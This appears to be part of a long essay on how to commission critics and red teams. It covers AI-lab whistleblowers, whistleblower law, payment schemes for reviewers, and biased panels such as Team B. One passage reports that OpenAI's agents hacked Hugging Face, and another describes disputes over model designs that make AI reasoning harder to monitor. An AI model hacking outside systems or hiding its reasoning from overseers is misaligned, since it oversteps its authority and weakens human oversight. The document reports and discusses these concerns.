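William Saunders, another signatory, made a more serious factual claim at a Senate hearing that September. The Decoder's *AGI system could be built in as little as three years* reports that he said that for long periods he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. This is what a former member can offer, since no outsider could have known it. But nobody seems to have publicly confirmed it. Saunders had also resigned in February, so OpenAI could have fixed the problem by the time he testified.

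Other parts of his testimony depended much less on inside knowledge. He thought artificial general intelligence (a system that could do most economically valuable work better than people) might be three years away, partly because of test results that OpenAI had published. Saunders (2024) also told the senators that he had resigned because he no longer trusted the company to make responsible decisions about such systems by itself. This was presumably his honest judgement, but other people who knew the same facts stayed at OpenAI.

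Former members can have influence without revealing anything new. In April 2025, more than 30 people, including nine former OpenAI employees, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene in the company's plan to leave the control of its nonprofit parent, according to Goldman (2025). The plan was already public. In May, after discussions with both attorneys general, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Other groups had also been pressing for this.

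### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September 2026, the best-known departure of that year. He posted on X that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post had more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, of "gambling with our lives".

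Coxon's main revelation was that his colleagues are sincere when they talk about extinction, which people outside the laboratories often suspect is marketing. A petition for the US government to pace AI development partly supports him. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Zvi quotes an OpenAI researcher who had signed it. She counted 1,386 signatories and guessed that they were 8–10% of all employees at the leading laboratories. This shows worry among a sizeable minority, but roughly nine in ten hadn't signed, and people can want a slower pace without expecting everyone to die by 2030.

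He revealed less about what Anthropic was doing. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he had worked there for only four months and hadn't seen the company compromise safety to beat its competitors. He feared it would have to cut corners later. To his credit, he said so plainly when it would have been easy to exaggerate.

His finances show why interests need careful reading. He left two months before his Anthropic equity would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from the company's success. He still owned equity in OpenAI, which could in principle benefit from damage to a rival. A financial motive is unlikely, however, because he also criticised OpenAI and called for the whole industry to coordinate and perhaps pause, which would presumably hurt his own investment.

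Within days Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Elon Musk said that AI development should slow down. Coxon may have contributed to this, but the companies were already under pressure after OpenAI's agents hacked the software company Hugging Face in July. METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to OpenAI's records and wrote a report on the hack. The report had shaken Coxon, who was then an insider at another company, and helped to persuade him.

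### The three researchers OpenAI fired

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The three said this was a pretext and that they were fired for being outspoken about safety and working with outside researchers, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

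Nobody outside can settle this yet, because the researchers say they never received a written explanation and OpenAI hasn't published its evidence. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, says investigators suspected the three of leaking information about model designs to an outside safety researcher. The investigators found that some of the three had used disappearing messages on Signal, which the company hadn't approved for this purpose. OpenAI said this wasn't the only reason for the firings. Wang said the company told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She said she had opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately, and a spokeswoman said OpenAI had no problem with the access itself.

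The researchers' criticisms are easier to judge than their dismissals. They said they had objected inside OpenAI to possible new model designs that would make an AI's reasoning harder for people to read. Grievance can't explain this concern, because Balesni and Korbak had led a paper on the same subject in 2025, before they joined the company, and Wang was a co-author. Commissioners can often check whether a former member held a view before the quarrel began.

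OpenAI's research leaders agreed that the industry, including OpenAI, needed to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring. Korbak also said he had warned colleagues that METR wouldn't get enough access when it investigated the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI confirmed that one of its vice presidents had wanted to keep its intellectual property from outside groups. In October METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share from a later pilot project. These facts support Korbak's account of a dispute over access, but don't show how much access METR needed.

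After the firings, the three published a letter asking OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they feared their former colleagues no longer knew what they could safely say. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations. Korbak said people still at the company had told him they were afraid to raise concerns or talk to third parties. His account is second-hand and he is an interested party, but frightened employees are unlikely to confirm it under their own names. If he's right, the company lost three critics, and some of the employees who remained became less willing to speak up.

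At a New York City Council hearing on 5 October, Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI answered questions about the firings. Dugan reports in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* that Dwyer hadn't been involved in the decision and said OpenAI had strong policies against retaliation. Coxon, Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, also testified. Coxon said it was more likely than not that humanity would lose control of AI. The reported testimony from these three was mostly warnings about the future and opinions of the companies' culture, which are much harder to confirm than a contract or a security gap.

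### Whistleblower law

In September 2025, California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which includes the first American whistleblower protections written for frontier AI companies. The act protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report catastrophic dangers to the authorities. It also requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The wording seems aimed at current employees, so it may do little for someone who speaks up after leaving.

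The Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further. It would protect current and former employees, as well as contractors, when they report a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger, even where no other law applied. This would address one of the main complaints in the "Right to Warn" letter. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried to speed the bill through the Senate in late September 2026, but that it was still pending on 5 November.

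Whistleblower protections also appeared in the Great American AI Act, a draft that two members of the House released in June 2026, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the two members split the draft into 11 bills, none of which had reached the House floor by mid-September. KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reports that the New York City Council is considering a proposal to give whistleblowers part of the fines that AI companies pay. Grassley's bill offers no such reward.

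These measures mainly help people who report a danger to the authorities. They probably wouldn't protect a former employee who described the same danger to a charity's or funder's red team, so a commissioner can't rely on them in place of the company's permission.

### What the numbers show

No study seems to have compared former members with other critics by planting faults in a plan and counting how many each group finds. The nearest quantitative evidence is *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010), which examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed about 17% of them, compared with about 10% for auditors and 7% for the main financial regulator.

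This is decent evidence that people with inside knowledge find faults that professional inspectors miss. It is little evidence that leaving helps, since many of these employees still had their jobs when they discovered the fraud. Hiding a fraud is also different from making a bad plan in good faith. Research on the "revolving door" between companies and their inspectors is even less relevant, because it is mostly about regulators and auditors who go to work for the companies they used to check.

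The AI cases show that some former members know important things, but they can't be used to estimate how often former members would improve a red team. People hear much more about former employees who made striking accusations than about those who left with nothing to report or whose complaints turned out to be wrong.

### Conditions for recruiting former members

The commissioner should first find out what a former member is allowed to say. If the organisation commissioned the review, it can release them in writing for that purpose. An outside commissioner needs the organisation's agreement. The release should cover the papers people signed on joining as well as on leaving. The organisation can reasonably keep some secrets. Anthropic, for example, agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access" but excluded model architectures. When a restriction remains, the former member should list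 the subjects they can't discuss, so that readers don't mistake silence for approval.

Former members should disclose any equity, their current employer, legal disputes, close friendships with people under review and the circumstances in which they left. Friendships and equity could make a critic too gentle as easily as a grievance could make one too harsh. Disclosure helps an arbiter decide which claims need more checking, though it doesn't remove the bias.

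Finally, the commissioner should limit how old the inside knowledge can be. Suppose 3% of what a former member knows about an organisation goes out of date each month. Then 69% is still true after one year, 48% after two years, and 40% after 30 months, which is roughly the time between Kokotajlo's departure and his testimony in New York. The real rate depends on the subject, since a company can fix a security gap in an afternoon while its leaders' habits last for years. A limit of one or two years therefore makes sense for claims about current practice. It also helps if the critic dates each observation so that a current employee can check whether it is still true. An argument that the organisation's basic assumptions are wrong needs no such limit, as long as the organisation still holds them.

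## Does paying critics get better criticism?

Most outsiders and former members have other jobs, so a commissioner who wants them to spend a week on a critique will often have to pay. *Doing EA Better* recommends paying red teams. There is decent evidence that payment persuades more people to take part, but very little that it improves their criticism, and some researchers think it can make people less careful.

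### What each kind of payment rewards

A flat fee gives critics no financial reason to invent faults, but it also gives them none to keep looking once they've found enough to fill a respectable report.

Critics paid per fault will tend to look for ones that are quick to find and easy to prove. The obvious remedy is to pay more for serious faults. Ruben Arslan, a scientist who offers money for errors in his own research, lists his prices in *Bug Bounty Program*. He pays €10 for a coding error that changes a number in a supplement and €400 for one that changes the main conclusion in a paper's abstract. A missing citation earns only a beer because, although Arslan thinks missing citations can be serious, he wants to avoid long arguments about them. A commissioner would have the same trouble pricing the criticism that a plan's basic assumption is doubtful, which could be the most valuable point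 in a report and the hardest to prove.

Most entrants in a prize contest are unpaid. If 50 people each spend 40 hours competing for a single $25,000 prize, they earn an average of $12.50 an hour, but 49 earn nothing. Entrants have a reason to write one impressive essay instead of a dull list of 20 small mistakes, and to guess what the judges will like. The charity evaluator GiveWell spread the money a little more widely in its criticism contest by paying $5,000 for each honourable mention.

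A salary or grant pays for sustained work. GiveWell used its own employees when it examined its four top charities in 2023. About five research staff spent two weeks on each charity and found four mistakes and ten areas that needed more work, according to *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Top Charities* (2024). *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* later gave GiveWell's rough estimate that the exercise led to $37 million in grants it wouldn't otherwise have made and prevented another $20 million, out of about $340 million. That's a large effect for about 40 weeks of work, even allowing for help from other researchers, though GiveWell was judging its own improvements.

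Salaried critics know where to find the data and have time to follow up a suspicion. But they depend on whoever pays them, so it matters who controls the money.

### Bug bounties and diminishing returns

Paying per finding is routine in software security. On Code4rena, for example, sponsors put up prize money, security researchers compete to find flaws in smart contracts (programs that handle cryptocurrency), and judges arbitrate.

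An example with invented numbers shows why such schemes produce so many duplicates. Suppose a program has 80 easy flaws and 20 hard ones, and each hunter has a 30% chance of finding each easy flaw and a 2% chance of finding each hard one. If they work independently, ten hunters will find about 78 easy flaws but only about four hard ones. Ten more hunters would submit about 244 correct reports but reveal only about five new flaws.

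Paying the second group of ten hunters a flat fee would waste most of the money. Paying only the first person to report each flaw is cheaper, but then nearly all of the second group's work goes unpaid. (Arslan gives the second and third people to report an error a beer and his thanks.) Someone also has to read all 244 reports.

Competition can push hunters towards harder flaws if those flaws pay enough. Suppose an easy flaw takes an hour to find and a hard one takes 40. Without competition, the hard flaw would have to pay 40 times as much to be equally attractive. But if a hunter has a 10% chance of being first to the easy flaw and an 80% chance of being first to the hard one, the hard flaw needs to pay only five times as much.

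A small red team can avoid much of this duplication by giving each member a different part of the work.

### The Red Team Challenge

Lakens and Tiokhin (2020) describe in *The Red Team Challenge (Part 3)* how a group of researchers hired a red team in May 2020 to criticise a scientific study. Nicholas Coles, who helped organise the project, and three co-authors volunteered a manuscript they were ready to submit to a journal. Cursor's *Successful test with 'red team' for criticism on research plan* explains that the manuscript was about whether smiling makes people happier by itself or because someone has told them it will.

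Twenty-two people responded to a call on social media and a blog. The organisers randomly chose one for each of five areas: the science of emotion, research design, statistics, computational reproducibility (whether the code gives the reported results when someone else runs it), and a "wildcard". Each received $200 and had three weeks to look for errors anywhere in the project, with full access to the materials, data and code.

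The organisers had considered offering the critics co-authorship instead. They decided against it because a critic who was too severe might make the paper unpublishable and so lose the reward.

The five critics submitted 107 reports. Arslan, the arbiter, read them along with the authors' replies and concluded that the reports contained 18 unique "critical" issues. The organisers donated to charity for each issue, giving $100 for a major one that might invalidate the paper's inferences, $20 for a minor problem with computational reproducibility, and $10 for a minor issue that the authors could easily resolve. The donations came to $660.

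"Critical" overstates some of these problems, since Lakens and Tiokhin count only five major errors. Two of the five were previously unknown limitations of a key manipulation, the part of the experiment meant to produce the effect. The others were a flawed power analysis (the calculation of how many participants a study needs), an incorrectly reported statistical test and missing information about the sample. The donations fit this count. Five major errors account for $500, and the other 13 issues would account for $160 if three were worth $20 and ten were worth $10. Cursor reports six critical errors, but that would leave only $60 for the other 12 issues, which would have cost at least $120.

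Adding the $1,000 in fees to the donations gives a total of $1,660, or about $92 per critical issue and $332 per major error. The cost was low partly because the critics earned only about $17 an hour, based on an average of 12 hours each. At $100 an hour, the cost would have been $370 per critical issue and about $1,330 per major error. These figures exclude the time Arslan and the authors spent on the 107 reports, about six for every critical issue. Some of the other 89 reports could have been duplicates or true but trivial, rather than false positives.

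The criticism led Coles and his colleagues to postpone their submission and begin a new study to deal with some of the problems. Lakens and Tiokhin point out that the original study would have been much better if Coles's group had heard these criticisms before carrying it out, which is a good reason to hire a red team early.

But the project provides little evidence about the effect of payment, because it had no comparison group. The critics were paid, but they also had the data and code, clear instructions to look for errors, and separate areas of expertise. Any of these could explain why they found so much. Nobody planted errors in the manuscript, so we don't know what share of its errors the critics found. Lakens and Tiokhin firmly conclude only that a paid red team "can be done". To test the effect of payment, somebody could give the same manuscript and data to paid and unpaid critics,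 and ask an arbiter to judge the reports without knowing who wrote them.

The critics told the organisers that the donations weren't a strong motive and that they were happy to find problems for decent pay. This doesn't necessarily count against paying critics per finding, because someone who is indifferent to earning $100 for charity might feel differently about earning it for themselves.

### Can payment make critics worse?

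Crowding out happens when payment weakens a person's own motives for doing something. Many people read a colleague's draft carefully because they enjoy it or think they owe it to their field. If the colleague offers them $20, the favour may start to feel like a badly paid job, and they may do only $20 worth of work.

Bravo, Squazzoni and Takács tested this with 136 students at an Italian university (*Does incentive provision increase the quality of peer review?*). The students played a game in which an investor, who stood for a journal editor, received 10 units of money and chose how much to send to an "author". The experimenters tripled this amount, and the author decided how much to give back. In most versions, a reviewer also rated how each author had behaved in an earlier round, and investors saw the rating before they decided how much to send.

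Authors gave back an average of 2.0 units with no reviewers, 6.9 with unpaid reviewers, and 3.8 with reviewers who received a fixed payment of 10 units. The paid reviewers also had lower standards. Unpaid reviewers typically gave a positive rating to authors who had returned about a third of their money, while those with a fixed payment accepted a quarter or less.

Two other versions tied the reviewer's pay to another player's earnings. Reviewers who earned the same as the author were also lenient, which supports the Red Team Challenge's decision not to offer co-authorship. Reviewers who earned the same as the investor did nearly as well overall as unpaid reviewers, with authors giving back 6.4 units, but cooperation fell in the second half of the game.

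Bravo and colleagues conclude that fixed payment was the worst of the reviewing schemes and that journals should be extremely careful about offering money. I think this is too strong. Each scheme was tested on just one group of 27 students, who played each other repeatedly, so a few unusually mean people in one group could explain part of the difference. The fixed payment was worth 25 euro cents a round. The reviewers also didn't have to find anything, because the experimenters told them exactly what the author had done, whereas a critic who has to check someone's code for 12 hours needs skill and patience as well as goodwill.

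Crowding out is probably a bigger risk with colleagues than with strangers. Colleagues may already feel obliged to help, and payment could weaken that feeling, whereas outsiders who have never heard of the organisation feel no such obligation. Sincere opponents of a plan presumably won't stop caring about it because they are paid, though they may worry about looking bought.

### What happened when journals paid reviewers

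*Effect of Monetary Incentives on Peer Review Acceptance and Completion* (Cotton, Alam and colleagues, 2025) reports the cleanest recent test of payment, which covered 715 invitations to review papers for the medical journal *Critical Care Medicine*. For six months the journal alternated between two-week periods when it offered reviewers $250 and periods when it offered nothing.

Reviewers accepted 53% of the paid invitations and 48% of the unpaid ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Payment had a clearer effect on completed reviews, which followed 50% of paid invitations and 42% of unpaid ones. Paid reviews also arrived sooner, after a median of 11 days instead of 12.

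Payment made no visible difference to the quality of reviews. *Monetary Incentives for Peer Review at a Medical Journal*, a conference abstract on the same trial, reports that editors scored 205 of the 333 reviews and that the median score was 75 out of 100 in both groups. This is mildly reassuring for anyone worried that payment crowds out reviewers' other motives. But editors' scores are only a rough measure of how well reviewers find faults, because an editor may not know which errors a reviewer missed.

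For every 100 invitations, the journal would pay about $12,400 and get seven or eight more reviews than it would without paying. That's more than $1,600 per additional review, because most of the money would go to people who would have reviewed anyway. Cotton and colleagues estimate that paying all reviewers would cost the journal nearly $150,000 a year.

They also cite an earlier experiment by Chetty, Saez and Sándor (2014) at the *Journal of Public Economics*, in which offering a $100 gift card cut the median review time by eight days. Reviewers had to meet a deadline to get the reward, and this may be why the smaller sum had a much larger effect on speed. After the offer ended, those reviewers were no slower than others with the same deadline, which is some evidence against lasting crowding out.

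*Biology Open*, another journal, changed much more than reviewers' pay in a pilot in the second half of 2024. It recruited 80 reviewers in advance for about 20 manuscripts. EASE's *A step towards feasible payments for reviewers?* (2025) explains that some received a retainer of £600 a quarter to review up to three manuscripts, while others received £220 per manuscript. The retainer cost the journal £200 per review if it sent a reviewer three manuscripts, £300 if it sent two and £600 if it sent one. The pilot's report, *Fast & Fair peer review*, found payment per manuscript more cost-effective. Authors waited an average of 4.6 working days for a decision, according to *Biology Open 2024*, about a tenth of the usual time.

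The journal then extended the scheme to most new submissions, and paid the £220 only if a review was good enough and on time. Research Information's *Biology Open paid peer review model cuts times to five working days* reports these results for 2025:

| | Conventional review | Paid scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Invitations accepted | 23% | 67% |
| Accepted invitations that led to a review | 87% | 98% |
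| Average working days to first decision | 37.7 | 5.5 |
| Manuscripts eventually accepted | 61% | 59% |

Payment probably caused only part of this improvement. The paid reviewers had signed contracts before the journal sent them anything, so they had in effect already agreed to review. They also had a strict deadline. At *Critical Care Medicine*, where money was the only change, reviews came one day sooner, so the contracts and deadlines may explain most of the improvement at *Biology Open*.

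The evidence on quality is also weak. Editors gave fewer low scores to the paid reviews, as the journal would hope, since it can refuse to pay for bad ones. But according to a critique of the pilot on PREreview, a site where researchers review new papers, the editors apparently knew which reviewers were in the scheme, and they used a scale with only three levels. The critique estimates that the pilot cost more than £2,000 per manuscript, including staff time, and that a longer-running scheme would cost £500 to £1,000.

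Gorelick (2026), in *Biology Open 2025*, argues that a steady overall acceptance rate shows the journal didn't become less rigorous. Gorelick edits the journal and helped design the scheme. The argument isn't very convincing, because reviewers could miss twice as many statistical errors and still recommend the same share of papers. To his credit, he also warns that payment may not have caused the rise in submissions that year.

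Across these journals, payment mostly affected the things reviewers were paid to do, such as finishing a review or meeting a deadline. None of the journals paid reviewers by the number of real errors they found, and none of these trials counted those errors. Even *Paying reviewers and regulating the number of papers*, an opinion article in favour of professional paid reviewers, says researchers still need to find out whether payment improves quality.

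### Paying for errors in published papers

ERROR, a project at the University of Bern, pays reviewers for finding errors in influential papers in psychology and related fields. Psychologist Malte Elson and his colleagues launched it in February 2024. Dementia Researcher's *Cash for catching scientific errors* describes how the reviewers look for mistakes in code, statistics and citations. Elson argues that science currently finds such mistakes by luck. For example, a famous economics paper by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff contained errors that might have gone unnoticed if Thomas Herndon hadn't tried to reproduce its results.

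ERROR pays reviewers a flat fee, plus more for the errors they find. A reviewer who finds nothing gets at least $285, and one who finds significant errors can get more than $1,000, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Cash reward for finding errors in influential articles*. If the review leads to a recommendation that the journal retract the paper, the reviewer gets another $2,835.

The minimum fee is sensible because it pays reviewers even when they honestly report finding no errors. The retraction bonus is riskier because a reviewer whose work leads to a recommendation to retract could earn more than 13 times as much as one who finds the paper sound. That gives reviewers a strong incentive to describe a doubtful choice as a fatal mistake, so the scheme needs an arbiter who gains nothing from a retraction.

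By July 2025 ERROR had published four complete reviews, and one had found a major error that affected a paper's core conclusion, according to *The ERROR project*, a post on a statistics blog. The project aims to publish about 100 reviews in four years, and at a steady pace it would have published about 35 by that date. With only four reviews, the true rate of such errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 80%.

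Paying reviewers can't solve one of ERROR's main problems, which is that authors have to agree to take part, as The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* notes. ERROR pays authors too, but those who suspect their paper is wrong still have a good reason to refuse, so the papers it checks may be sounder than average. A commissioner who lets each department decide whether to face the red team would have the same problem.

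The Unjournal, a nonprofit, pays researchers to rate papers and write public evaluations of them. Its evaluators don't earn more for a harsh verdict, so they have less reason to exaggerate than ERROR's reviewers do. Because the evaluations are public, other researchers can check whether the criticisms are right. That would make The Unjournal a good place to compare paid critics with unpaid ones.

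### Who can afford to criticise for free?

Payment might also improve criticism by changing who provides it. Twelve hours of unpaid work is a much larger sacrifice for someone paid by the hour than for a professor with a secure job. Some people will make that sacrifice anyway. *Doing EA Better*, for example, was the unpaid work of people who cared a great deal about the subject. A commissioner who relies on volunteers will hear mostly from people with spare time or strong feelings, and may miss a competent statistician who has neither.

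The Red Team Challenge gives some reason to think that paying critics helps. Its applicants ranged from established scientists to a student in Brazil, according to Cursor. Several of the critics it hired didn't think authorship of a paper would help their careers, so the usual academic reward might not have attracted them. Arslan's unpaid form for reporting errors drew only one submission, though it led to a published correction. These are anecdotes, and the challenge's publicity and clear deadline may also have drawn applicants.

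At *Critical Care Medicine*, offering invited reviewers $250 had no clear effect on how many agreed to review. But the editors had already chosen whom to invite, so the fee couldn't attract people who never heard about it. A commissioner who wants new critics should advertise the work as well as pay for it.

The form of payment matters here too. In the earlier prize example, each entrant had a 2% chance of winning $25,000, which is worth $500 on average. Somebody who needs to pay the rent can't spend 40 hours on those odds, and would be much better off with a guaranteed $500. Bug bounties have the same drawback when they pay only the first person to report a flaw. A flat fee is the easiest for poorer critics to accept, especially if the commissioner pays part of it in advance.

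A low flat fee can also exclude people. The Red Team Challenge paid $17 an hour, which was good pay for some students but poor pay for an experienced statistician. A commissioner who needs a rare skill will probably have to match what people with that skill earn elsewhere, even though paying everyone the same may be simple and seem fair.

For researchers without money, Lakens and Tiokhin suggest a network of volunteers who act as red teams for each other's projects. This would cost nothing and might avoid crowding out, since people would be returning a favour. But a critic whose own project is next has a good reason to be gentle. The network could reduce this problem by ensuring that nobody reviews the work of a person who will later review theirs.

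## Who should choose the critics?

Commissioners who choose their own critics can settle the verdict before anyone has opened the plan, whether they want reassurance or a "hatchet job".

Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of the qualified critics in a large field would call a bad plan seriously flawed, and that 20% would say the same of a sound one. If the commissioner picks five critics at random, at least four will condemn a bad plan about 53% of the time and a sound plan less than 1% of the time, so a harsh verdict is strong evidence against the plan. But a commissioner who knows the field can easily find five critics who would condemn even the sound plan, or five who would approve even the bad one, and the verdict of a panel chosen this way is almost useless as evidence.

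The panel's arguments may still be worth reading, because a hand-picked critic can find a real mistake. But readers have to check each argument instead of counting how many critics agree. Checking is fairly easy when a critic says a sum is wrong, and much harder when a critic says a foreign government secretly wants to dominate the world.

### Team B

In the 1970s the CIA and the other American intelligence agencies jointly wrote National Intelligence Estimates, secret assessments for the president and senior officials. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, thought the estimates of Soviet nuclear forces were too optimistic. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978), the board's chairman wrote to President Ford in August 1975 to propose a "competitive analysis" of the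 same data. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, suggested that the board first examine an estimate already under way. The board did so, found weaknesses and asked again in April 1976. George H. W. Bush, who had replaced Colby by then, agreed.

The board's members also took an active role in choosing the outside experts, who formed three B Teams. One studied Soviet low-altitude air defences, another the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and the third what Soviet leaders were trying to achieve. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the third team, which people now call Team B, and helped with the recruiting. The CIA's memo on an August meeting, *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976), mentions that he hoped to bring in Paul Nitze, who later appeared on the team's advisory panel.

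Team B's report, now declassified as the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), says openly that the organisers "deliberately selected" analysts who took a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. The team was asked whether a good case could be made that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the estimates suggested, but not whether one could be made that they were less ambitious. The members had at most twelve weeks, which they admitted was too short.

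Team B concluded that the agencies' estimates had consistently understated the Soviet threat. In its view, the agencies relied too heavily on satellites and other technical sources, and assumed that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. Americans mostly saw such a war as mutual suicide, so the agencies supposed that the Soviet Union wanted weapons mainly to deter an attack. Team B thought Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win a nuclear war. It also thought they wanted military superiority, with "global Soviet hegemony" as the ultimate aim, and that the danger might peak as early as 1980 to 1983.

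### Was Team B right?

Many of the team's specific claims were wrong. Fareed Zakaria, a journalist, notes that it expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, when the real number was 235. Anne Hessing Cahn, who worked at the US arms control agency from 1977 to 1980, reviewed the team's allegations about weapons and said they were all wrong. Raymond Garthoff of the Brookings Institution reached nearly the same conclusion. He added that the team's mistaken "corrections" to the official estimates always made the Soviet Union look more dangerous.

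A panel whose members all lean in one direction would probably make errors in that direction. When critics disagree, some of their mistakes cancel out or a colleague catches them. Team B's members all leaned the same way, so none of them had much reason to question a frightening number.

Its defenders reply that the agencies had also been wrong, in the opposite direction. Albert Wohlstetter, a professor at the University of Chicago, had argued in 1974 that the CIA systematically underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would deploy. Team B said that the 1970 estimate had put the Soviet military budget at only half its true size. Some people inside the agencies took the criticism seriously. According to the CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977), officials asked for an independent assessment of the criticism, which drew on a review of estimates going back to 1960. Another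 internal comment released by the CIA said that Team B had given "a disturbing portrayal of the intelligence record" and that the agencies needed to correct the problems.

Team B still has defenders. The historian Derek Leebaert wrote in 2002 that Team B had made mistakes of its own but that Russian sources had shown it to be right on the key issues. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprints part of Team B's report and argues that some of the analytical habits the report criticised still harm American intelligence.

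Richard Betts, a political scientist at Columbia, offers a way to reconcile these views by separating Soviet military doctrine from Soviet political aims. Virtually nobody disputed that the doctrine was offensive if a war came. But there was much more evidence that Soviet political leaders would do almost anything to avoid nuclear war. Team B concentrated on the doctrine and treated it as evidence of the political aim. So it seems to have found a real fault in the estimates, the habit of assuming that the other side thinks like one's own, but also to have reported many false positives.

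### What the selection did

The Senate committee looked at how the exercise had worked, without trying to judge whose estimates were correct, and decided that the make-up of the team on Soviet objectives had "predetermined" the result. Gary Hart, a Democratic senator on the committee, called the exercise "little more than a camouflage for a political effort". In January 1977 The Harvard Crimson reported the complaint that the panel was one-sided. Bush himself later said the approach lent itself to manipulation.

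But the committee praised the two technical B Teams, which had a real exchange with the agencies' analysts and made a constructive contribution, although the advisory board had helped to choose their members too. The committee didn't test why they did better. The likely reason is that people can settle an argument about a missile's accuracy with measurements, so a biased critic who is wrong will usually lose, but they can't settle an argument about what Soviet leaders want that way. If that's right, a commissioner can be fairly relaxed about who picks the critics of an engineering plan, but should worry much more when the subject is somebody's intentions or an organisation's basic assumptions.

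Choosing people who sincerely disagreed with the estimates was also reasonable. The experiments on authentic dissent suggest that such people help a group more than colleagues who play a role, and the agencies' own analysts were there to defend the other side. The mistake was to recruit dissenters from only one side. With a second small panel, the board could have included people who thought the estimates were too alarming, and then seen which criticisms held up.

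The agencies chose badly too. They sent fairly junior specialists to debate famous and articulate opponents, and these specialists were cast as "doves" although they held a wide range of views. To judge whether a criticism is sound, a commissioner needs somebody competent to defend the plan as well as somebody competent to attack it.

### The Climate Working Group

In 2025 US Energy Secretary Chris Wright picked his department's own panel of dissenters, the Climate Working Group. He chose John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer, who all question prevailing climate science and policy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration’s climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026). Shortly before, the White House had dismissed more than 400 scientists who were working on the next National Climate Assessment, the government's main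 report on climate change.

The group's report, published on 29 July 2025, argued that warming from carbon dioxide might do less economic damage than people commonly believe, and that aggressive policies to cut emissions could do more harm than good. On the same day, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to repeal its 2009 "endangerment finding" that greenhouse gases threaten human health and the environment, as Volcovici notes in *U.S. federal court says Energy Department climate group violated law*. Most American climate regulation depends on this finding. The EPA used the group's report to support its proposal.

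In a 459-page reply, more than 85 scientists and other experts called the report biased, full of errors and unfit to guide policy. Two campaign groups, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, sued under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, a 1972 law that requires groups advising the federal government to hold public meetings and keep open records. The working group had met in secret at least 18 times.

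The department argued that the law didn't apply because the group had only exchanged facts with an official, and that the case no longer mattered because the group had disbanded. On 30 January 2026 Judge William Young rejected both arguments and ruled that the department had broken the law. But he refused to stop the department from using the report or keeping it online, and he dismissed the EPA from the case because he saw no persuasive evidence against the agency. The repeal was then in its final review at the White House. The ruling was about procedure, so it didn't settle whether the report's science was right.

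McKitrick, a member of the group, defends it in *How A Highly Politicized “Follow The Science” Crowd Is Using Litigation*. He says that its members demanded and received complete editorial independence, had nothing to do with the EPA's proposal, and asked the department to publish their report separately so that nobody would confuse the two. He denies that they were secretive, saying that they always knew the draft would go out for public comment. He points out that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change also picks its authors in private and keeps its drafts confidential.

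Public comment is a real safeguard, and the 459-page reply is an example of it working. But editorial independence protects critics from interference only after the commissioner has chosen them. If Wright already knew roughly what these five people thought, he had no need to edit their report. McKitrick's statement that they gave no policy advice also conflicts with the judge's finding that they did.

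The 85 critics of the report weren't neutral judges either. They volunteered because they objected to it, so their number is weak evidence that any particular objection is correct.

The working group was in a worse position than Team B in one respect. Team B's opponents still had their jobs and could argue back in formal meetings, but the administration had already dismissed the scientists whose assessment was the obvious target for a climate red team. Critics can't improve an assessment after the scientists writing it have gone, and a report by critics alone is a poor replacement for it.

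### When the factory chooses its inspector

Both panels were harsher than the consensus. The best evidence about mild critics comes from Gujarat, a state in western India where the most polluting factories have had to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. Each factory chooses and pays its own auditor.

Many auditors were apparently not taking all the measurements. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. The system did have strong safeguards on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, couldn't audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report.

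Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator. They took 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and assigned about half of them at random to new rules:

- The researchers chose each factory's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
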